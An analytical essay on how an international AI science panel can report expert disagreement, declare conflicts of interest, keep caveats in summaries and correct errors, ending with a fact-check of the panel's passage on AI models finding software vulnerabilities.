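Panels may hide disagreement because they expect readers to lose confidence in them, but the evidence suggests that this depends on how they express uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which people read figures such as unemployment statistics with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all, while a vague verbal warning that the true number might be higher or lower reduced it more.

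Reporting that experts disagree seems to reduce trust more than reporting a range of estimates does. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on several kinds of scientific uncertainty and found that telling audiences about conflict among experts typically had negative effects, whereas error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. This counts against a claim Hulme reports from the literature on consensus, that publishing credible minority views can make science more authoritative.

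These results do not justify hiding disagreement. If experts are divided about a claim, readers should trust it less, so some of the lost trust is warranted. Most of the experiments also measured how members of the public reacted to a short text, so they are weak evidence of how a government official would react if she relied on a report for years and then found out that half the panel had rejected the passage she used. The results do suggest that a panel should give figures where it can. "Of the 40 members, 31 accepted this estimate and nine thought it too high" is probably safer than "experts disagree".

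### Tests for including a dissent

A drafter can ask four questions about any dissent, whether it comes from a member or from outside. The table applies them to the 2007 ice-sheet objection and to Salvaggio's objection to the UN panel's definition.

| Test | Ice-sheet objection | Definition of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would it change the claim if it were right? | Yes, by raising the upper end of the range | Yes for the definition, but not for any finding about what AI systems can do |
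| What evidence does the critic offer? | Glaciers that had already sped up, and past rises that models could not explain | The wording of four official definitions, which shows that people disappeared from the text but not that policy suffers |
| Has the critic answered the best objection? | Yes: when IPCC authors pointed to their qualifications, the critics explained why these were not enough | Partly: Salvaggio accepts that loose wording may help policy keep up with technology, but says this does not excuse leaving people out |
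| What interests does the critic have? | No obvious financial stake in a higher figure | His publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is also a donor to the panel |
| Result | Include it, with a figure beside the main range | Mention it in a sentence where the report defines AI |

The tests carry different weight. The panel can leave out an objection that would not change the claim, or that comes with no evidence or specific argument. If the critic has ignored a good reply, the panel should report the reply as well. A critic's interest in the outcome is never enough to exclude a dissent, but it is a reason to check the evidence more carefully and to tell readers about it.

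In criticizing the UN panel on flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer promotes his own summary of the "mythology" around Anthropic's Mythos model and complains that the panel ignored him and others. He therefore has a personal stake in whether the panel cites such work, but that doesn't affect whether the contrary results he points to exist, which anyone can check.

Once a dissent qualifies for inclusion, the space it gets depends on how much it would change a reader's decision and how many members support it. Support alone is a poor guide. If two members of 40 think a cost estimate is 3% too high, a note is enough. If the same two have good evidence that a safety test misses a dangerous capability, their objection belongs in the main text, along with the number of members who hold it. Stating the number discloses the dissent without exaggerating its support.

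Outside dissenters are harder to count, but it is usually enough to say whether the objection comes from one research group or several, and whether they have new data. The drafter should not write "critics argue" for both a single blog post and a dozen independent studies.

### Panel members' interests

The test of interests also applies to the people who write the report. Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two industry members, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. A passage comparing AI models may affect the business of these members' employers.

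Experts can also have an interest in alarming findings. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero and is its co-president. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for its work on a new form of advanced AI. Five days later, the UN panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident, and Bengio said the incident raised serious questions about how developers currently train AI agents. If governments accept that current methods are unsafe, LawZero's alternative becomes more attractive.

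A reader would want to know about this connection, just as they would if a member from Google had helped write a passage praising Google's models. The connection does not show that the money influenced the brief. Bengio had warned about such risks long before the announcement, people often start organisations because of what they already believe, and the brief is the work of a panel of 40.

Kahl (2026) points out in *One Expert, Many Seats* that institutions tend to check such roles one at a time, so each may follow its own rules while nobody considers how the roles interact. Bengio sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme, which awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756. Asked about this in the House of Lords, the government replied that the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund, but did not say what interests the board's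 members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio.

On 25 September, Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation that reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which makes it harder to dismiss the matter as speculation by critics. The acknowledgement is not evidence that any finding is wrong, because a conflict of interest can exist without having biased anyone's judgement.

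The UN has safeguards beyond requiring disclosure. According to Kahl, it assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures where necessary, including recusal from decisions. He considers this an example of good practice.

The public cannot see how these safeguards worked for a particular passage. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the July report. The report named the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. For comparison, Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review declarations in confidence. They recommend full publication for the UN panel because AI companies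 are so powerful.

If members' declarations of interest are published, some good candidates may refuse to reveal their finances, and opponents may use a declaration to attack a member without reading the evidence. Excluding everyone with an interest would be worse, because the panel would lose most of the people who know how developers build and test their models. It would be better for members with a stake in a passage to explain the evidence and answer their colleagues' questions, while others draft the conclusion.

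In a line under each chapter or brief, the panel could then list the relevant interests and who stepped aside. For the September brief, that line would include LawZero and its new funding, along with any member's ties to OpenAI or its competitors.

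## Keeping disagreement in summaries and correcting the report later

Many ministers will read only a report's summary, but panels tend to put their caveats and conflicting results in the chapters. Caveats disappear because people shorten the text in stages. A chapter's author condenses a study, an editor condenses the chapter into the summary, and a press officer condenses the summary. Each of them checks the new version against the previous one, so every change looks small, and nobody checks the last version against the study.

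A summary can also leave out a whole disagreement. In the body of its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy span an order of magnitude, and it reports both the fall in young Americans' employment and the Danish evidence of almost no effect. It also lists jobs and productivity among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. None of this is in the three-page summary, where the panel writes that economic gains are "not automatic" and that AI may displace workers unless countries invest in skills and institutions. A minister who reads only the summary could easily conclude that researchers agree about AI's effect on employment and that only the policy is left to settle.

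One more sentence would have prevented this, such as "Studies conflict on how AI affects employment, and forecasts of its effect on growth differ about tenfold." More usefully, the panel noted in a footnote that experts in a large forecasting exercise disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about whether AI would advance. A government can use that to decide which evidence to watch for.

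### Tracing each sentence to its evidence

The IPCC asks its authors for a "traceable account", an explanation in the chapters of how they got from the evidence to each confidence rating. Statements in the summary for policymakers end with the numbers of the supporting chapter sections in curly brackets, so a reader who doubts a statement can find its basis in a few minutes. The UN panel's summary has no reference or section numbers, so a reader has to search the rest of the report for the matching passage.

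Someone who did not write the summary should check each factual sentence against the passage in the body and the original study, because section numbers alone don't guarantee that the summary and the chapter agree. The checker compares what the researchers measured, what they compared it with, whom or what they studied, and how certain they were. This has to happen after the last edit, because a late cut can make a checked sentence inaccurate. If a three-page summary contains 60 factual sentences and each takes 20 minutes to check, the work takes 20 hours, or half an hour for each of the UN panel's 40 members.

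A checker would find some errors just by comparing the summary with the chapters, before opening any study. In the summary, the panel writes that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". In the chapter on the economy, it says that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary leaves out the country, changes the date by five years and replaces "roughly" with "over". A minister in Kenya or Brazil would naturally take the figure as worldwide.

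### The tenfold increase in materials discovery

The panel's summary credits "agentic AI systems in self-driving chemistry labs" with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. In a self-driving lab, machines run the experiments and software chooses the next one. In the body, the panel twice describes the same gain as more than tenfold "data throughput". The two passages have different reference numbers, but both cite the same study, Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues' *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025).

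The researchers made cadmium selenide quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, by pumping the ingredients through a thin heated tube. Labs of this kind normally set a flow rate, wait for the output to settle, measure it, then try another setting. Delgado-Licona and colleagues changed the flow rate continuously and measured throughout, so a single run covered reaction times from about 1 to 8.5 minutes.

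The researchers collected their data in 15 runs of 24 minutes each, or 360 minutes in total. They calculated that the usual method would have taken 4,414 minutes, 12.3 times as long, if the lab waited four times the reaction time before each measurement. The factor depends on how much detail the researchers want, and they used data points half a minute of reaction time apart. With points a minute apart, the same arithmetic gives a factor of about 6, and for a single measurement the two methods take about equally long.

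None of this measures how fast anyone discovers materials, because cadmium selenide dots were already well known and the team used them as a test case. The comparison was with other self-driving labs, not human chemists. AI also did not produce the gain, which is the most serious problem for the summary. The researchers chose the conditions for the 15 runs in advance, spreading them across the possible range. When software later chose the experiments, the lab went back to the slower method.

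| Stage | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Study's supplement | By calculation, 12.3 times less time to collect the same data on one known material | – |
| Body of the UN report | More than tenfold data throughput in materials discovery | The material and the comparison are missing |
| Summary of the UN report | More than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery by agentic AI systems | Data collection has become discovery, and AI gets the credit |

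The researchers' university also overstated the result. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports that the lab identified the best candidates "on the very first try after training". According to the supplement, the software had ten attempts at each of four target colours. Its first attempt was always within 5 nanometres of the target wavelength, which is impressive, but a later attempt came closer for all four colours. A drafter who relies on press releases will repeat such errors, and the A-Lab dispute is a reason to check the word "discovery" with particular care.

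### The 60% saving in screening

The panel also states in the summary that, in some fields, AI may have cut the work of screening articles for literature searches by about 60%. In the body, it supports this with one study from the *Journal of Dentistry*, Chan and colleagues' *Assessing the article screening efficiency of artificial intelligence for Systematic Reviews* (2024).

Chan and colleagues tested ASReview, a program that learns from examples and puts the most promising articles at the top of the list, on six topics in gum disease. On average, all the relevant articles were in the first 39.8% of the list, so reading the other 60.2% would have added nothing. The researchers call this a potential saving. A team doing a real review would probably save less, because it doesn't know when it has found the last relevant article. Suppose the list has 10,000 articles and the last relevant one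 is number 3,980. If the team reads another 1,000 to be safe, it saves 50% of the reading instead of 60%. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) tested three rules for deciding when to stop.

Still, the panel's figure is reasonable. The HEDCO Institute cut its manual work by about half when it used AI screening in three reviews that it keeps up to date. *Artificial Intelligence Software to Accelerate Screening for Living Systematic Reviews* reports that researchers using another tool, LitQuest, still had to screen 45% of records by hand on average across seven reviews, and all of the records in one review. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* reports savings from 31.7% to 100% in eight reviews. The panel could therefore keep the claim and improve the wording: "AI tools have often saved about half the work of screening articles, though the saving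 varies widely, and in one review there was none."

### Language versions and the press release

At launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. The panel may add translations, and its page has the current list. flyingpenguin objects that people who read Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish got the conclusions without the 386 references, the section on gaps in the evidence or the disclaimer.

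The objection is fair, although Ottenheimer exaggerates when he says these readers receive "pure vendor claims". The examples of software flaws he attributes to Anthropic's marketing are not in the summary. The materials claim is a better example of the harm. The more accurate phrase about data throughput appears in the English body, which an official who reads only Spanish can't read.

Translating a whole report takes money and time, and the panel had little of either to spare before the Geneva meeting. If it cannot translate everything at once, it should at least translate the disclaimer and the evidence gaps, which together take up less than two pages, and add a table of the sources behind each sentence in the summary. A second translator should check that the translation keeps words such as "may" and "roughly".

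The 1 July press release is worded even more loosely. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, a UN Under-Secretary-General, as saying that the uneven effects of AI described in the report are "now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". Gill also coordinates the secretariat that supports the panel. Most readers would take "verified" to mean that someone had repeated the measurements or checked the data. The panel only synthesises existing research, and its wider consultation with outside experts is still to come, so "independently assessed" would have been accurate.

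Officials will always want a strong quotation in the press release, and the panel may have no power to edit it. But a panel member can read the release before publication and object to any factual statement that goes beyond the report. The release should also mention the most important disagreement, because journalists on a deadline may read nothing else.

### A procedure for corrections

The UN panel says in the opening pages of its report that a field moving this fast requires "a commitment to revision". It doesn't explain there or in its next steps how to report an error or what will happen afterwards. flyingpenguin suggests asking the Co-Chairs whether the next annual report will correct the record. That report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027, so an error from July 2026 could stand for ten months.

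Like other existing models, the IPCC's error protocol solves part of the problem. It lets people report mistakes, and the IPCC publishes the resulting corrections, but it covers only avoidable errors of fact. That limit is reasonable for climate science, where most findings change slowly, but an AI panel also needs a way to say that a statement that was correct when published has gone out of date.

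In a living systematic review, researchers repeat the literature search at set intervals and revise the review when new studies warrant it. A panel could do this every three months for the ten or so findings that matter most to governments, and print the date of the last search beside each. Readers could then tell whether a finding is unchanged because nothing new has appeared or because nobody has looked.

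The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates add new evidence between editions, but they are separate documents, so someone who downloaded the main report earlier won't see them. The UN panel's thematic briefs have the same limitation. The panel also chooses their subjects for urgency, and the planned ones include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, so a brief is unlikely to correct the sentence about materials.

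A procedure for an AI panel could combine these elements. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may report an error | Anyone, including panel members, by naming the sentence, the problem and the evidence |
| Who decides | Two members who did not draft the passage, after hearing from those who did |
| Deadlines | A reply within one week and a decision within 30 days; for a serious challenge to the summary, a notice beside the sentence within one week |
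| Public log | Every report received, with the decision and the reasons, including rejected ones |
| Versions | A number and date on every version, with the changes marked and old versions still available |
| Scope | The panel corrects the body, the summary, all translations and the press release together |
| Type of change | "Correction" if the statement was wrong when published, "update" if later evidence changed it |

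Separating corrections from updates protects the panel as well as its readers. Critics can accuse the panel of hiding a mistake if it silently replaces an old benchmark score, but labeling every new score a correction makes the report look much less reliable than it was.

An entry for the materials claim might look like this:

| Field | Proposed entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | Executive summary, sentence on self-driving chemistry labs |
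| Problem | The study measured the speed of data collection, and AI did not cause the gain |
| Decision | Accepted as a correction |
| New wording | "By changing how an automated lab runs its experiments, researchers collected data on a known material about 12 times faster, by their own calculation, than the usual method would have allowed." |
| Also affected | Two passages in the body and the summary in all six languages |

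With this wording, the sentence no longer belongs in a paragraph about the benefits of AI agents, and the panel might prefer to delete it.

The main objection to an open procedure is that companies and campaigners could flood it with complaints. Requiring each complaint to identify a specific sentence and provide evidence would stop most general ones, and the panel can answer duplicates together. Opponents will also quote the log as proof that the report is unreliable. But they may attack the report even without a log, as the IPCC found after its error about Himalayan glaciers, and a panel that has already published its correction is in a better position to reply.

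### When a cited paper collapses

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about the effect of an AI tool on more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the work, which seemed to be the kind of evidence a panel would want, a large randomised study of AI's effect on real research. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

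A panel that had cited the paper in January 2025 might have made no avoidable error, because the problem was not yet public. Under a rule like the IPCC's, it could argue that it had nothing to correct. An AI panel therefore needs a separate rule that the loss of a source triggers a review, whether or not anyone was at fault.

The panel should first put a notice beside every passage that cites the paper. The notice should say that MIT has disowned the work. It should not say that the author invented the data, because MIT did not publish the details of its review. The drafters should then look for passages that depend on the paper indirectly, for example through a review article that included it. If the panel averaged the paper's result with others, it has to recalculate the average without it and reconsider its certainty rating.

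Next, the panel decides how much of each claim to keep. The 44% figure has no other source, so it must be removed. A broader statement that AI helps scientists find materials may stay if other studies support it, but the panel should judge those studies afresh. It should not keep the sentence and just look for a new reference, because that search would turn up only favourable evidence.

Losing the paper is not evidence that AI fails to help scientists. In the earlier calculation, a reader who saw three favourable studies and suspected no selection gave the claim a 93% chance of being true. If one of those studies turns out to be worthless, the chance falls to 84%, the same as if the reader had seen only two. A failed replication would lower it further.

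The reference should stay in the list, marked as disowned, so that anyone who has quoted the passage can find out what happened. The panel should also write to the governments that received the report, because an official who used the 44% in a research budget has no reason to look at the reference list again. Preprints need separate, regular checks. No journal had published Toner-Rodgers's paper, so a panel that watched only for journal retractions could have missed that the paper had been disowned.

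## Worked example: the UN panel's passage on AI and software vulnerabilities

The July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a box on pages 35 and 36 about the "dangerous cybercapabilities" of advanced AI. The box is mainly about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but kept from general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Davi Ottenheimer criticised this passage for repeating a company's claims and leaving out contrary results. It makes about ten claims, which one person could check in less than a working week at three hours each.

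### The claims and their sources

The panel gives three numbered references in the box, and most of the claims there have no reference. Number 17 is Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing. Number 72 is a blog post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Number 229 is the International AI Safety Report's Key Update of October 2025. The panel cites it for a remark about biological threats, and it is too old to be evidence about Mythos.

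| Claim in the box | Kind | Panel's source |
|---|---|---|
| Within weeks, "advanced preview models" found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Existence | None |
| A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Existence | None |
| A model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run 5 million times | Existence | None |
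| A model produced reliable attacks from publicly known flaws in Linux | Existence and reliability | None |
| Advanced models drove a "1,000% surge" in the discovery of flaws in Firefox | Real-world effect | Mozilla |
| Success on CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 tasks, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year | Trend | None |
| AI can find and exploit flaws faster than human teams | Comparative | None |
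| Advanced capabilities are concentrating in one part of the technology sector | Comparative | None |
| Developers limit access to selected organisations | Company policy | None |
| Advanced models may help private actors to spread biological threats | Real-world effect | Safety Report |

The panel's box cites Anthropic only for the launch of the programme, but much more of its content comes from the company. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux examples as part of Anthropic's April announcement. Readers can't tell this from the box, because it names Mythos once at the start and then refers to "a model" or "a frontier model". Writing "Anthropic reports that Mythos found" would have solved most of the problem.

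The OpenBSD example is well supported, since the system's developers have patched the flaw, though only Anthropic can say how much help Mythos had in finding it. The panel writes that the models worked "autonomously", but at Mozilla the model searched where people had decided it should look. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, engineers there built a system that pointed the model at particular files, had it demonstrate each flaw with a working test, and removed duplicates.

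The CyberGym score is weaker evidence than it appears that AI agents can discover software flaws. The benchmark measures how well they reproduce known flaws, and the panel doesn't say who ran the tests.

### The 1,000% surge

The panel writes that the discovery of flaws in Firefox rose by 1,000%, from 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. But an increase of 1,000% would give only 220 to 330 fixes. The actual increase is 2,015% from a baseline of 20, or 1,310% from 30. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives the 2025 average as 21.5, so Mozilla fixed nearly 20 times as many flaws in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025.

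The panel may have mixed up two comparisons. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, reports that Mozilla found over ten times more flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos than in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The percentage is too low, but the rest of the sentence is overstated. The 423 flaws are those for which Mozilla released fixes in April, regardless of when they were found, so the number is not a rate of discovery. AI also didn't find all of them. Mozilla credits Mythos with 271 of the flaws it fixed in Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, roughly a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third with older methods. By this count, Mythos found about 308 of the 423, or 73%.

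Mozilla's engineers also deserve some of the credit, since Mozilla attributes the improvement to both better models and better techniques for using them. Fixes had already risen to 60 to 70 a month in February and March, before the jump in April, and the team had built its system with publicly available models. Mozilla does not report how many of the 271 flaws an older model would have found using the finished system.

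One month is also too short to establish a new rate. Some of the flaws had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years, so the number may fall again once engineers have cleared the backlog.

The result is still impressive. The company rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity and published a sample of the reports for outsiders to examine. Mozilla had an interest in justifying its work with Mythos, but few companies would invent hundreds of flaws in their own product.

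### AISLE's tests

Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. By 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement, he had published tests of eight cheaper models on flaws Anthropic had showcased. Most of the models have open weights, but at least one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, does not.

Fort gave each model the function that contained the flaw, with some explanation of its context and often a hint. The models had no tools and did not have to search for anything. The table combines his main results, which AISLE graded itself.

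| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the corrected FreeBSD code as safe | Grade for explaining the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
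| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

The score of eight out of eight is for a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, which the panel never mentions. Of the examples in the box, Fort tested only the OpenBSD flaw. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. GPT-OSS-120b, the most successful, is unlikely to have memorised the answer, since OpenAI released the model in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced the flaw.

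Fort added the tests on corrected code after a reader, Chase Brower, noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it was fixed. The six models with complete results found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but its three runs on the corrected code, even if independent, are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%. It also raised a false alarm in another of Fort's tests, on a short piece of code that only looks unsafe.

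### A fragment or a whole codebase

The main objection to these tests is that Fort had already done the searching. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compares a full search to finding a needle in a haystack and Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw.

This difference matters because false alarms can far outnumber real flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which have a flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags two thirds of the sound functions will produce 6,660 false alarms, so only one in every 667 reports will be a real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the corrected FreeBSD function looks so much like the flawed one. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms for ten real flaws.

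Fort concedes much of this. He calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full search and doesn't claim that they could find and exploit these flaws unaided. He replies that a well-designed system narrows down the code before the model examines it, as both Anthropic's and AISLE's do, and filters out false alarms afterwards. He concludes that the system matters more than the model. AISLE's business is building such systems, so this conclusion suits the company.

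Fort reports that AISLE's system has found over 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in more than 30 projects, and that it got its best results with models from companies other than Anthropic. This is good evidence that a well-built system can find real flaws without Mythos, but Fort doesn't say which models found which flaws, so it isn't evidence that the small models in his tests could do so.

A second company, Vidoc Security, gave two publicly available models the tools of a coding agent. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. This is stronger evidence against the claim that only Mythos can find such flaws than a single answer from a model without tools, though the models were again tested on a flaw that Vidoc already knew about.

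### What the tests refute

AISLE's tests show that Mythos is not the only model that can understand the OpenBSD flaw. The panel wrote that Mythos found the flaw. The tests provide little evidence about that claim, and Fort accepts that the kind of results Anthropic describes are real. The panel only implies that such capabilities are exclusive, by writing that capabilities are concentrating among a few developers who restrict access to them.

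That implication is too broad. Some cheaper models can analyse some of these flaws once a person or a program has located the code. It is unclear whether they could have found the same flaws in a full search, because Fort did not test them on a whole codebase or run Mythos on his own prompts. He also did not test the FFmpeg, Linux or Firefox examples.

The panel could have made this point by quoting the developer. On 22 May, Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, although it considered these models worse than Mythos at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them. This admission is useful because a company has little reason to understate its product's lead.

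The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. A panel should treat this as dissent, because it is an expert's judgement and not a new test.

### The UK government's evaluations

The best independent evidence for a gap between Mythos and other models came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In April, AISI tested Mythos on tasks that require breaking into a target to retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

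AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos, which AISI tested in May, finished in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

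Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and the improvement from three to six could be chance. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. Attacking a network is also a different skill from finding unknown flaws in Firefox. The evaluations therefore support the claim that Mythos was ahead of other models at long, independent attacks on weakly defended systems, which is narrower than the panel's claim.

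AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes some of the largest jumps the institute had ever measured to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026. It also found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not adapt its set-up to them. If the same lag applied to Mythos, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos's jump. The panel probably could not have used this analysis, since AISI wrote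 it after GLM-5.2 came out.

These findings are compatible with Fort's, because a small model can explain a flaw in one function and still be months behind on a task with dozens of steps.

### Counting the flaws since April

The panel writes that the models found "many" unknown flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software, and the security company VulnCheck has been using it to check Anthropic's claims. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the latest count, based on the ledger of 2 November.

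| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic says it has found | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| – reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| – fixed | 217 |

Anyone who quotes the 217 fixes has to choose which total to compare them with. They are 0.6% of all the possible flaws, most of which were still awaiting review, and about 4% of the roughly 5,100 that Anthropic had reported. Patrick Garrity calls the record a "staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), but the number of fixes depends on volunteers' time as well as on the quality of the reports.

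The ledger also undercounts fixes. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's 217 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger omits fixes by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco to their own software. Mozilla's 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox exceed the ledger's total.

It is harder to say how many of the reports are valid. According to Anthropic, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94.2%. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and by early November had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet decided on nine. They had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 reports they had decided on.

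The curl reports came through a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company lacked the staff to validate everything. AISLE had also found flaws in curl earlier, so fewer may have been left to find. A panel should quote both figures and say which kind of report each describes.

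VulnCheck and Anthropic disagree about the duplicates. Garrity thinks they suggest that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that many were duplicates of the company's own findings, which would make them a bookkeeping problem. But in an earlier review, VulnCheck noticed several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of the flaws may therefore not have been, in the panel's words, "previously unknown", but VulnCheck doesn't link this finding to the examples in the box.

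Some of this was public before the panel published. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. Critics' figures go out of date as well. In mid-April, VulnCheck could confirm only one catalogued flaw from Glasswing, according to CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026), but still quoting that number in July would also have misled readers.

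### Ottenheimer's charges

Ottenheimer is mostly right about the panel's sources, although he gets the details wrong. He says that the box rests on references 16, 17 and 72, which he calls a closed circle of self-interested documents. Reference 16, Anthropic's technical report on Mythos, is not in the box. The panel cites it on page 12 when discussing how developers set their own safety thresholds. But the examples without references do come from Anthropic, so counting only the numbered references understates how much the panel relied on the company. He is less fair to Mozilla, whose post could be checked and was not Anthropic's marketing.

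Ottenheimer is wrong that the record was "frozen at 7 April". Mozilla's post dates from May and covers fixes released in April. The panel did leave out Anthropic's own May update, as he says, but the omission did not only help Anthropic. The update reported a low number of patches, but also more than 10,000 serious flaws that partners said they had found. The panel also left out AISI's results, which would have further strengthened the case for Mythos, and Ottenheimer doesn't mention them either.

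Ottenheimer's best criticism is that the panel omitted AISLE's tests. They were public before the panel had done most of its work, they concerned one of its own examples, and it could have covered them in a clause. But he greatly overstates the result on flyingpenguin, where he writes that eight open-weight models reproduced Anthropic's showcase flaws and that the OpenBSD claim is "False. Disproven." Not all eight models had open weights, and only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, after Fort had shown it the right code. The flaw was almost certainly real, since OpenBSD's developers patched it.

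Ottenheimer also objects to the timing. Anthropic had promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days, which by his count made it due on 6 July, the day the Geneva meeting opened. He accuses the panel of treating this promise as proof. The panel cited the announcement in the box for the programme's launch, and elsewhere for points about risk thresholds and dangerous capabilities, but never for the promised report. Waiting for that report would have made the panel miss its own deadline, but it could have told readers when the report was due so they knew when to look for more evidence.

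He wants the panel to adopt a rule that no capability claim may rest on a vendor's word alone. This is stricter than requiring the panel to name the vendor and say that nobody else has tested the claim. For the OpenBSD flaw, the panel could have met even the stricter rule by citing the patch from OpenBSD's developers.

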